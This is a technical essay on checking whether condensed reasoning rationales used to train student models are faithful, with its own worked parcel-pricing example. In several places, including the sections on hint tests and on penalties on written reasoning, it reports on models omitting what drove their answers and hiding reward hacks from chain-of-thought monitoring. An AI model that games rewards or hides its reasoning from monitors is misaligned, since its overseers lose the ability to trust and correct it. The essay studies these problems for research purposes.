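Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports how often models acknowledged six kinds of hint when the hint had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher for NVIDIA's guardrail data, ether0 and R3, so many condensed rationales derive from traces by a model that often left out what had changed its answer. Traces that left out the hint were also longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length is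 not evidence that it is faithful.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The hints changed the answer in about 29% of the hinted runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how acknowledgment is measured. Young's three classifiers gave different results, and their agreement fell almost to the level of chance on hints about what someone else believes.

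A hint test has the advantage of not depending on the labels. Young notes that about 6.7% of the labels in MMLU, the source of 300 of the questions, are wrong. Those errors would cause mistakes in a label-consistency filter, but a hint test checks whether a trace mentions the hint that changed the answer, regardless of which option is correct.

Young describes a smaller study whose results are more worrying for filtered data. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other teachers behave like this, a label filter will make the problem worse, because it keeps the examples in which the hint was right and removes those in which it led to a wrong answer, where the teacher usually mentions the hint.

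### What a missing hint means

The hint test covers only cases where the answer changes. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in those cases. It counts this omission as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strict, since a cue that had no effect on the answer doesn't belong in an explanation of how the model reached it.

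Even when the hint does change the answer, omitting it from the trace can mean several things. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that some apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. A trace that gives four real reasons and omits a fifth is different from one that invents all its reasons, but both fail a standard hint test.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how an omission can happen without any invented reasoning. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and hidden information can influence them while the text stays plausible. For example, a teacher might multiply 20 by 15, get £300, and be about to stop. A note of 250 in the margin makes it slightly more likely to check the tariff again, and it finds the £250 maximum. Its trace would then contain a real calculation that led to £250, without mentioning the note that prompted the check.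 Nobody could find a fault in this trace by reading it, but on a question without the note, the same teacher would answer £300.

A teacher's rationales could mention every planted hint and still leave out other influences on its answers, such as having seen the question in its own training data. A hint test checks only whether the rationales mention the one factor that the researchers added, so a good result is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

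### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Other tests change the trace instead of the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated traces by Claude models, paraphrased them or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, it probably didn't need the reasoning. The answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

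Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, ran a gentler version of this test on eight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense and analysis. They fed each trace back to the model one step at a time and asked for an answer after every step. If u₁, …, uₙ are the steps and ŷ is the model's final answer, its confidence after i steps is

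cᵢ = P(ŷ | x, u₁, …, uᵢ).

A flat series suggests the answer was fixed before the model wrote anything, while a rising one suggests the text helped produce the answer.

Three of the models were students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. These distilled models changed their first answer after reasoning in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The distilled models' confidence in their final answer often rose sharply near the end of the trace. So distillation seems to produce students that use the reasoning they write, at least when they train on full traces.

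Part of the difference may reflect the distilled models' weak first answers. They started out much less certain, and the instruction-tuned models often reached the same final accuracy while rarely changing their answers. Distilled models have also had little practice at answering without reasoning, as they must at step zero of the test.

Whether a model relies on its trace is a separate question from whether the trace is truthful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted two kinds of hint, a Stanford professor's supposed opinion and a block of metadata containing an answer. In the two smaller distilled models, traces that never mentioned the hint still moved the model step by step towards the hinted option, in much the same way as traces that acknowledged it. The models trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, were usually confident in the hinted answer from the start, even when the trace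 acknowledged the hint.

The nudged parcel trace shows that text can affect the teacher's answer without fully reporting what led to it. If the trace is cut before the second look at the tariff, the teacher answers £300, so the text matters to the answer, but it omits what caused the second look. Conversely, "The margin says 250, so £250" could be an accurate report from a teacher that would have given the same answer without writing anything. A truncation test would class that sentence as idle, even though it is faithful.

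### Does a useful trace have to be faithful?

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, responds to the hint studies. Its main objection is that the hints were too easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is no reason to expect the trace to show it. If using a hint takes substantial reasoning, most of that reasoning should appear in the text.

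To test this, METR wrote 131 clues, ranging from plain statements to a brainteaser hidden in an email exchange. It paired them with mathematics questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. The answers were whole numbers and the questions were not multiple choice, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR also estimated how often each model could work out a clue without written reasoning. Among 21,272 traces in which the clue was too complex for the model to do this, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

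This result is based on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a trace passes if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in using it. One of METR's invented examples passes even though the model claims to have seen the calculation in a dream. Under the strict definition, which requires a mention of the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

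METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, only the question, the trace and the output, and asked it whether the solver had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which the solver had used one and 96.2% of those in which the solver hadn't. Even when the clues were simple enough to use without any written reasoning, it identified 99% of the cases in which the solver had used one.

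o3 identified the cause of the answer from roughly what a filter sees, but the two groups of traces were different, so this isn't a counterexample to the argument from identical text. The models couldn't solve the questions that came with clues, so they couldn't write a valid solution to hide that they had copied the answer. The traces without clues came from questions the models could sometimes solve. By contrast, any competent teacher can write the correct sum for the parcel question, whether or not it used the sum to reach its answer. After label filtering, most training questions are ones the teacher gets right fairly often, so they are more like the parcel question than METR's mathematics questions.

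METR's reply is strongest for developers who want to catch a model doing something complicated, such as planning sabotage. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls reasoning that helps with this monitorable, and separates monitorability from faithfulness and from whether the reasoning merely matches the final output. A label filter tests something close to that match. METR gives good evidence that a trace can be monitorable without being strictly faithful, but we can infer little from this about a rationale that has only passed a label check.

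The reply also depends on the teacher needing to write out its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, a teacher like Astra will need to write out its reasoning on fewer questions.

### What a summary leaves out

Even when a teacher's trace mentions what caused its answer, condensing can remove that mention. In the parcel example, the original trace mentioned the margin note, but version A left it out. If a is the share of hint-driven traces that mention the hint, and b is the share of those mentions that survive condensing, then a × b of the condensed versions of these traces mention it.

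Young's data give a rough idea of how small b can be. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only about 28.6% of their answers to the user. An answer with a short explanation is a kind of condensed rationale. If every answer that mentioned the hint followed a trace that also mentioned it, about a third of the mentions carried over into the answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. A simpler explanation is that short text leaves out most things, and the keyword search can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who trains on the short text loses the mention.

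Many developers never have the full trace. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic's Claude API and OpenAI's Responses API both return a short summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Typically, a cheaper and less capable model writes this summary. Developers who collect reasoning from these services therefore get text that another company has already condensed, and they can't check whether it is faithful to the trace.

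The study compared a small number of hidden traces with the displayed summaries. For Claude, the recovered traces contained about five times as much reasoning as the summaries. One summary covered only the last part of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics. Such a summary could still end with the correct answer and pass a label filter.

In 9 of 18 traces by Claude Opus 4.8 on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. With only 18 traces, half is a very rough estimate of how often this happens. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the model working out the answer without writing the steps and then checking it, or remembering it from training and then finding a proof. But the order is important evidence of how the model reached its answer, and compression can easily remove it. A compressor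 that turns "The answer should be 70. Let me verify" into a derivation ending in 70 keeps all the mathematics but removes the sign that the answer came first.

Condensing also limits where METR's argument applies. A teacher that needs to write down a long calculation has to do so in its trace, because it reads its own earlier text while working. The condensed rationale is written only after the answer, so the teacher never works from it, and it can leave out steps the teacher needed. Even a perfect result for the trace in a truncation test would not be evidence that r′ is faithful unless someone also compared the two texts.

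### Reasoning the teacher never wrote

A rationale can be useful training text even when the teacher never wrote it. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read a question and a teacher's final response and write a reasoning trace that could plausibly have led to that response. They then trained small student models on either the teacher's original traces or these reconstructions, keeping the questions and final responses the same. The table shows the students' scores as percentages.

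| Teacher | Traces | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Original | 49.3 | 23.0 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek | Reconstructed | 57.9 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 9.1 |
| Kimi | Original | 56.9 | 27.2 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Kimi | Reconstructed | 53.3 | 27.6 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| GLM | Original | 48.4 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |
| GLM | Reconstructed | 52.6 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
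| MiMo | Original | 54.0 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| MiMo | Reconstructed | 49.6 | 22.6 | 19.7 | 15.8 |

The reconstructions did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons on the three reasoning tests, but several of the margins are tiny, and each score comes from a single run. The 0.4-point lead with Kimi's responses on MATH-500, for example, is a difference of two questions. The student was also very weak, with 1.5 billion parameters and a score of 27.2% on GSM8K before training, so a stronger student might benefit more from the originals. But the reconstructions were clearly not much worse, which shows that a student can learn to reason from rationales that didn't come from the teacher.

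Three strong models, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, also wrote traces to fit the responses. For all four teachers, students trained on these traces had lower average scores than students trained on the reconstructions. Shen and colleagues had trained their model to prefer original traces over such imitations, so it had learned what real traces look like.

The reconstruction model hadn't learned to recover the original reasoning. Shen and colleagues say that higher student accuracy doesn't establish recovery, and that the reconstructions shouldn't be read as verbatim records of a teacher's reasoning. Their similarity test supports this caution. A judge compared a teacher's original trace with two reconstructions, one based on that teacher's response and the other on a different teacher's response with the same answer. It preferred the matching one 57% to 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%,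 so a final response carries some signs of how its author reasons, but not many. Students trained on the original traces also gave a higher share of safe responses than students trained on the reconstructions for three of the four teachers, and the same share for the fourth, so the originals contained something that the reconstructions lacked.

A teacher-answer check gives each example the same verdict in these two datasets, because it uses only the final response, which is identical in both. The argument from identical text therefore applies in a slightly different form, since here everything before the answer has been replaced.

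### When a penalty changes what a model writes

Filtering selects among existing texts, but training that penalizes certain text can change what the model writes next. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

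In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analyses a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, features of the solutions that are typical of hacking rose by 26%, even though the use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, which on its own would look like a success. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

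Google also looked at a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden from the grading, and the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate throughout training. This makes it fairly likely that the penalty was why the model stopped mentioning hacks in the other run, although there was only one small run of each kind.

Silent hacks can also arise without a penalty on the text. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that models which learned to exploit flawed training tasks almost never mentioned it in most cases, even though training rewarded only outcomes. Young puts the rate of mentions below 2%. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other threats to readable reasoning. One is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output, so habits from one can spread to the other.

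Running a filter once over a fixed dataset is different, because the teacher has already finished writing. Deleting a trace that mentions the margin note can't cause the teacher to hide the note in another trace. But deletion can still increase the share of the student's training examples that use a shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 traces that took a shortcut, and 112 of them don't mention it. If a developer's search patterns remove three quarters of the 888 that do, 222 of those remain, and the share that don't mention the shortcut rises from 11% to 34%, even though no trace was edited. Leakage filters that remove phrases such as "the given label" have the same effect, as does a compressor that removes the margin note as clutter.

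The difference narrows when the filter's results are used to train the model that writes the rationales. In STaR, each round trains the model on its own rationales that passed the filter, so a preference for text that doesn't mention hints can build up over several rounds. ConMax goes further by directly rewarding its compressor for text that makes a reader confident in the answer. If saying that an answer was copied lowered that confidence, the compressor would learn to leave this out, although Hu and colleagues didn't test for it. A developer who reuses a filter as a reward should plant hints before and after training and compare how many appear in the text.

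## Which filters test more than agreement with the label?

A label filter keeps all three versions of the parcel rationale because it compares them only with the label, £250. To reject B and C, or to notice what A left out, a developer has to compare the rationale with something else, such as the trace, an edited question or a written rule.

### Comparing the rationale with its trace

A developer can look for additions by splitting the condensed rationale into separate claims and searching the question and the trace for each one. The £12.50 rate in version C would fail this test. The developer can also check for omissions by listing the important claims in the trace and looking for each one in the rationale. This would show that version A lacks the margin note, provided the note is on the list.

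Some developers ask for faithfulness in the compressor's instructions. *MEMENTO* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for summaries of about 10% of the original tokens and forbids the model to omit facts needed later, invent new ones, or correct mistakes. Someone still has to check whether the model followed these instructions.

Language models can do this checking, but they seem to be much better at finding additions than omissions. The best evidence concerns medical notes, not reasoning. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of consultation notes. One note in each pair was intact and the other had a single planted fault, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered one in 202. A judge model scored each note against the consultation transcript, and the researchers measured how often the faulty note scored lower, counting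 ties as half. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79–94% for added or altered content but only 50–63% for omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

An added claim is a piece of text that the judge can look up in the transcript. An omission leaves no text to look up, so the question "Is anything missing?" doesn't direct the judge to anything in particular. Rewording the question, asking it eight times and having a program optimise the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the open question with many small ones:

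1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. The judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the intact ones. A prompt that had the model list the facts and check them in one call, with plenty of room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The best of the original eight designs flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, a difference of only 1.8 percentage points.

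The list explains only part of the improvement. On a held-out set, giving an ordinary judge the list raised its success on omission pairs from 57% to 63%, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. How the verdicts are combined also matters. At the same false-alarm rate, averaging them caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average.

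The four-step procedure picked out the faulty note in only 66% of pairs with an addition, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge design, so a developer needs both kinds of check. It missed all 57 omissions in which the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. On real notes from commercial products, it flagged 22.4% of those that had passed a separate review, so thresholds set on planted faults don't carry over to real notes. It also cost 45 cents per note, compared with 4.6 cents for the single list-and-check call and 0.4 cents for the cheapest judge.

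Reasoning traces probably make the second step harder. A medical note should keep most of the important facts from a consultation, but a one-sentence rationale should drop nearly everything in its trace, so the result depends heavily on what the grader counts as critical. The study also makes an earlier result less reassuring. Griot and colleagues had a single model compare condensed traces with the originals, and it rated about 98% of them faithful. If that model had the same weakness, the figure is better evidence that the condensed traces contain little invented content than that they omit little.

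Another way to look for omissions is to have a solver continue from the summary. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains a model to write summaries that let a solver continue working on a long problem. As a control, the experimenters replaced each summary with a verbatim copy of the most recent reasoning, within the same token budget, and found that accuracy depended on the content of the text as well as on shortening the context. This tests whether a summary kept what the solver needed. A summary of the parcel trace would pass even if it omitted the margin note, so the test is closer to measuring answer sufficiency than fidelity.

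### Changing a fact in the question

A rationale can match its trace perfectly and still use a bad method. To test the method, a developer can change a fact in the question and check whether the same method gives the right answer to the changed question.

Suppose the courier raises its maximum from £250 to £400, so the parcel now costs £300. Version A multiplies 20 by 15 and compares the result with the maximum, so its method gives £300. (Version A describes only what to do when the product is above the maximum, so the reader has to infer the other case.) Version B describes no usable method, so it gives no answer. Version C multiplies 20 by £12.50 and still gives £250.

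The choice of edit matters. The table adds a fourth rationale, D: "The maximum is £250, so £250."

| Change to the question | Right price | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum raised to £400 | £300 | £300 | £250 | £400 |
| Maximum raised to £280 | £280 | £280 | £250 | £280 |
| Weight raised to 30 kg | £250 | £250 | £375 | £250 |
| Weight cut to 10 kg | £150 | £150 | £125 | £250 |

D passes two of the four tests because its method is right whenever the cap applies. A developer who tried only those two edits would keep D. The useful edits move the parcel from one side of the cap to the other.

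The test also needs a reader that relies on the rationale, because a capable model may get the answer without it, as in a second-reader check. For arithmetic, a model can translate the rationale into a formula for a program to evaluate. For example, A becomes min(15 × weight, maximum), and C becomes 12.5 × weight. The model might fix a bad rationale while translating it, so a developer should first test it on deliberately broken ones.

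Using edits as a filter takes about one model call per rationale when a program can calculate the new answer. It takes far more work in fields such as law, where the JPO study needed legal collaborators to edit its 500 cases. There is little direct evidence that the filter improves a dataset. JPO used its edited cases to test trained students, not to choose rationales, so the argument for the filter rests mainly on the logic of the test.

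The developer can instead test faithfulness to the computation by rerunning the teacher with a changed input. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this kind of test to select training text. Another model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the original model will answer when the input changes. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right. If the developer changes the margin note to £280, a simulator that has read version A should still predict £250. A teacher that copies the note will answer £280, so version A fails.

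When reasoning fails the filter, the model tries to rewrite it. In a typical first round with planted cues, about 80% of the original reasoning passes and the model successfully rewrites 90% of the rest, so 98% of the training questions have a usable example. A rewritten text describes the model's behaviour better than the original did, but it isn't a record of the model's reasoning, because the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

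### Making the answer depend on the rationale

Altering rationales isn't new. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) responded to flaws in the rationales that models produced at the time. Of 100 rationales by GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. Amazon Science's account of the work for general readers, *Teaching language models to reason consistently*, calls the first kind vacuous and the second irrelevant.

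SCOTT tried to produce better rationales instead of filtering out bad ones. Its teacher, a model with 20 billion parameters, saw the correct answer a\* and wrote a rationale for it. At each step, the method compared how likely each possible next token t was given a\* and given a wrong answer a′, and chose the token with the highest value of

log P(t | a\*) + log [P(t | a\*) / P(t | a′)] = log [P(t | a\*)² / P(t | a′)].

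Suppose "body" has probability 0.2 with either answer, while "spine" has probability 0.1 with the right answer and 0.02 with the wrong one. Ordinary generation would choose "body". The contrastive score, which is the square of the first probability divided by the second, is higher for "spine" (0.1²/0.02 = 0.5) than for "body" (0.2²/0.2 = 0.2). When the teacher was asked why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries, it originally wrote that the back is not a fruit. With contrastive generation, it wrote that people need the spine to support the body.

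Human raters judged that the share of rationales with new information rose from 65% to 82%, and the share that justified the answer rose from 48% to 63%. The raters agreed with one another only modestly, and more than a third of the improved rationales still didn't justify the answer. The method doesn't test whether a rationale is true or logical. One rationale that raters preferred to the ordinary version argues that a dozen pickles are bad for high blood pressure because they contain 0.5 g of sodium, when the recommended daily intake is 2,400 mg. By those figures, the pickles contain about a fifth of the recommended daily intake.

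Label leakage is also a risk, since a word such as "no" is much more likely when the teacher knows that the answer is no. SCOTT's automatic evaluation might not catch this, because the paper's formula for what it calls LAS is just the gain in accuracy, without the adjustment for explanations that leak the label.

SCOTT's other technique trains the student on counterfactual examples as well as ordinary ones. In a counterfactual example, the teacher writes a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student has to give that answer after reading it. A tag marks the example as counterfactual, and the loss covers only the answer, so the student doesn't practise writing the false rationale. A student that answers from the question alone can't do well on both ordinary and counterfactual examples.

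This made students' answers depend more on their rationales, at about the same accuracy. A student trained on human-written rationales was slightly more accurate, but its answers depended little on its rationales. Randomly replacing half the tokens in them lowered its accuracy on one commonsense test by only about one point. Larger students were also more accurate and less dependent on their rationales.

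Dependence on the rationale is useful mainly if the rationale is good. A student that faithfully follows version C will misprice other parcels, but a person can see the wrong rate, correct it and expect the answer to change. Neither technique provides evidence about the teacher's own computation. Contrastive generation also requires the teacher's token probabilities and an extra pass through the teacher for every token.

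*VeriSpoof* (2026), a system for detecting synthetic speech, is a recent use of the idea. In 20% of its training examples with rationales, the developers reverse the statement about which part of a recording is synthetic and train only the decision that follows. They also test whether the decision stays the same when they edit a statement that isn't evidence. This is a sensible addition, because a student that changes its answer after *any* edit isn't following the reasoning either.

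### Checking whether a rationale applies the written rule

Safety classifiers have a written policy to apply, which most question-answering datasets lack. A rationale can contain the right verdict and a fluent argument for it but cite a rule that doesn't apply. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from SCOTT's) filters rationales for this fault.

Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, receives a policy with 25 risk categories, a message and the correct verdict, so it writes label-conditioned rationales. A judge then gives each rationale two scores. Policy grounding measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly to the message. Decision entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale. With S_pg and S_de for these scores, the filter keeps an example if

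λS_pg + (1 − λ)S_de ≥ τ,

where λ sets the balance between them and τ is the pass mark. Decision entailment is close to the judge checks described earlier, since it compares the rationale with the label. Policy grounding adds something that those checks lack, and the results suggest that it matters more. The table shows average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a student with 7 billion parameters.

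| Scores used in the filter | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 81.58 | 81.65 |
| Policy grounding only | 80.88 | 80.98 |
| Decision entailment only | 79.90 | 80.09 |

Leaving out policy grounding lowered performance more than twice as much as leaving out decision entailment. The differences are small, though, and the paper gives no figures for run-to-run noise.

The weighted average could let through a good argument based on the wrong rule. With equal weights and a pass mark of 8 out of 10, a rationale that scores 10 for entailment and 6 for grounding would pass. A separate minimum for each score would prevent this.

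The judge prompt printed in the paper, which covers only decision entailment, is also poorly suited to condensed rationales because it requires a rationale for a harmless verdict to rule out every possible harm. No single sentence can do that for 25 categories. A developer who used the prompt on one-sentence rationales would probably reject many good ones or teach the compressor to write "no other risks apply".

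A high consistency score doesn't guarantee a better classifier either. A student that Wang and colleagues trained on preferences between responses averaged 9.65 for consistency on harmful prompts, compared with 9.36 for ConsisGuard, but its F1 score was lower (80.69 compared with 81.58). Their ten benchmarks are also ordinary harmfulness tests, so they don't show whether checking how the reasoning applies the policy helps on unfamiliar policies. Such a check would probably help most there, since those are the policies where NVIDIA's students lost the most from one-sentence reasoning.

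ConsisGuard also trains the student to align its internal activations with those from highly consistent examples. This step acts on the student after filtering, so it doesn't help a developer judge the rationales or what happened inside the teacher.

### Combining several weak scores

If no single score is reliable, a developer might average several. Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, did this with about two million patents in 637 categories. Their teacher writes rationales of fewer than 60 words, which is similar in length to many condensed ones. Each example gets a trust score, the average of three parts:

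- how similar three independently sampled rationales are to one another;
- how similar the rationale is to a definition of the category;
- how well a judge thinks the rationale supports the category, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The filter drops examples that score below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. The table gives both micro-F1 and macro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common categories dominate, while macro-F1 gives every category equal weight.

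| Filter | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, rationales added to the input | 0.942 | 0.401 |
| Similarity among samples only | 0.932 | 0.354 |
| Judge only | 0.893 | 0.355 |
| Category definition only | 0.952 | 0.367 |
| All three, threshold 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 |
| All three, threshold 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 |

Filtering by the judge alone or by similarity among samples alone did worse than not filtering. The strict combined filter had the best micro-F1, but loosening its threshold to 0.8 helped rare categories considerably. A rare category has few examples, so a strict threshold can remove most of the ones a student model could learn from.

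In the combined method, the student never trains on the rationale, which only determines how much the label counts. The fairest comparison is therefore with a student trained on the same labels without trust scores, which got 0.821 and 0.401. The combined score is good at finding reliable labels here, but the experiment doesn't test whether the surviving rationales make good training text.

Two of the parts also test less than they appear to. The similarity to a definition is calculated without the patent, so a rationale that only paraphrases the definition would score well. The judge's score passes through a sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), before averaging. On the printed scale, the worst score of 1 becomes 0.73 and the best score of 5 becomes 0.99. Moving from "completely illogical" to "perfectly logical" therefore raises the overall trust score by only (0.99 − 0.73)/3, about 0.09.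 Rescaling the judge's scores evenly from 0 to 1 would give them much more influence.

Three annotators with experience examining patents rated 1,000 rationales for consistency, relevance and plausibility. Their ratings correlated at 0.685 with the combined score, more strongly than with any single part of it. The combined score therefore accounts for a little under half of the variation in their ratings, so it is useful for deciding which examples to review first but can't replace reviewing them.

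### Cutting a trace once its answer has support

A correct trace can also run too long when the teacher establishes the answer and then reopens questions it has already settled. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing this material before training.

They took 4,780 mathematics problems with correct traces and had a 27-billion-parameter editor delete sentences that came after the answer already had enough support. The editor could delete text but not rewrite it. To see what it had removed, they measured how hard the final answer was for another model to predict after each sentence:

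N_t = −(1/L) Σ log P(aᵢ | the trace up to sentence t, earlier answer tokens),

where a₁ to a_L are the tokens of the answer. N_t fell over the sentences that the editor kept, so they were making the answer easier to predict. It rose over the sentences that the editor removed.

Because a large editor takes a lot of compute, He and colleagues also trained a small boundary detector, built on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, to predict where the editor would cut. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics tests.

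| Student and source of traces | Uncut | Editor | Small detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen traces | 36.3 | 45.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek traces | 41.1 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen traces | 81.4 | 83.5 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek traces | 81.3 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

The smaller student improved a lot, and the small detector did nearly as well as the editor. When He and colleagues cut similar amounts at random positions, the Llama student averaged only 29.0, so the position of the cut matters.

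The results for the 7-billion-parameter student are mixed. With the Qwen traces, the editor's cuts lowered its MATH500 score from 85.8 to 84.4. Its average still rose, largely because its AMC23 score went from 62.5 to 70.0, a difference of three problems out of 40. The small detector's cuts made this student slightly worse overall.

Part of the Llama student's gain may come from shorter outputs. With the DeepSeek traces, its average response shrank from 4,967 tokens to about 1,940, which would help if the longer responses tended to repeat themselves or hit the token limit. He et al. acknowledge that isolating the effect of length needs further experiments.

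This check finds a part of the trace that is enough to reach the answer. It doesn't test whether that part is true, and it can reduce fidelity. If the parcel trace ended with "This matches the 250 in the margin", the editor could delete the only mention of the note. The editor might also delete a final check by substitution, although the end of a trace was valuable in the EPiC experiments. It therefore makes sense to shorten a copy for training and keep the original for anyone who wants to investigate the teacher.

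### Which check for which property

The table shows what passing each check would be evidence for. "Partly" means the check covers only some cases or relies on an indirect measure.

| Check | Answer sufficiency | Truth of the steps | Fidelity to the trace | Faithfulness to the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing claims with the trace | No | No | Yes, but weaker for omissions | No |
| Changing a fact and applying the rationale's method | Yes | Partly: the method, not every claim | No | No |
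| Changing an input and rerunning the teacher | No | No | No | Partly: only for the inputs changed |
| SCOTT's contrastive generation | Partly | No | No | No |
| SCOTT's counterfactual training | No | No | No | For the student, not the teacher |
| ConsisGuard's two scores | Partly | Partly: use of the policy | No | No |
| Combined trust score | Partly | Partly: through the judge | No | No |
| Cutting after the answer has support | Partly: for the text it keeps | No | No | No |

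Among the tests from earlier sections, RORA would add another check on sufficiency, and planted hints would add another on the teacher's computation.

### What to run on everything and what to run on a sample

A developer with little money should start with programs, which can check the whole dataset almost for free. For example, a program can require every number in a rationale to appear in the question or the trace, and can recompute every sum. The £12.50 in version C would fail such a check. Most projects can also afford one judge call per example. At 0.4 cents each, the price of the cheapest judge in the medical study, judging 100,000 rationales would cost $400. The judge should look for added claims or, if there is a written policy, for misapplied rules, since it is unlikely to notice omissions without a list.

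A detailed search for omissions can be expensive and still miss most of the faults. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 rationales lack an essential step, and that the single list-and-check prompt performs as it did on the medical notes. It would find 1,845 of the 5,000 faulty rationales and wrongly flag about 5,890 good ones. Running it would cost about $4,600, and deleting everything it flagged would lower the fault rate only from 5% to 3.4%. The four-step procedure would cost $45,000 for the full dataset but $225 for a sample of 500.

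The sample is more useful if the developer uses it to improve the compressor. If several sampled rationales omit a price cap that was in the original trace, the developer could add an instruction to keep limits and exceptions, then condense the traces again. This could fix thousands of cases that a filter would miss. Checks for changed facts that require an expert also belong in a sample, as does any test that reruns the teacher.

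Finding no faults in a sample shows less when the sample is small. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen rationales and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 1%, because a dataset with a 1% rate would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes the reviewer notices every fault. If the reviewer catches only half, the same result rules out only rates above about 2%.

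Developers can measure how many faults their checker misses by planting some, as Fox and colleagues did. They could delete one essential step from each of 100 sound rationales, mix these with intact ones and count how many of the altered rationales the checker finds. They should do this with their own data, since the detection rates for medical notes may be quite different from those for condensed reasoning.
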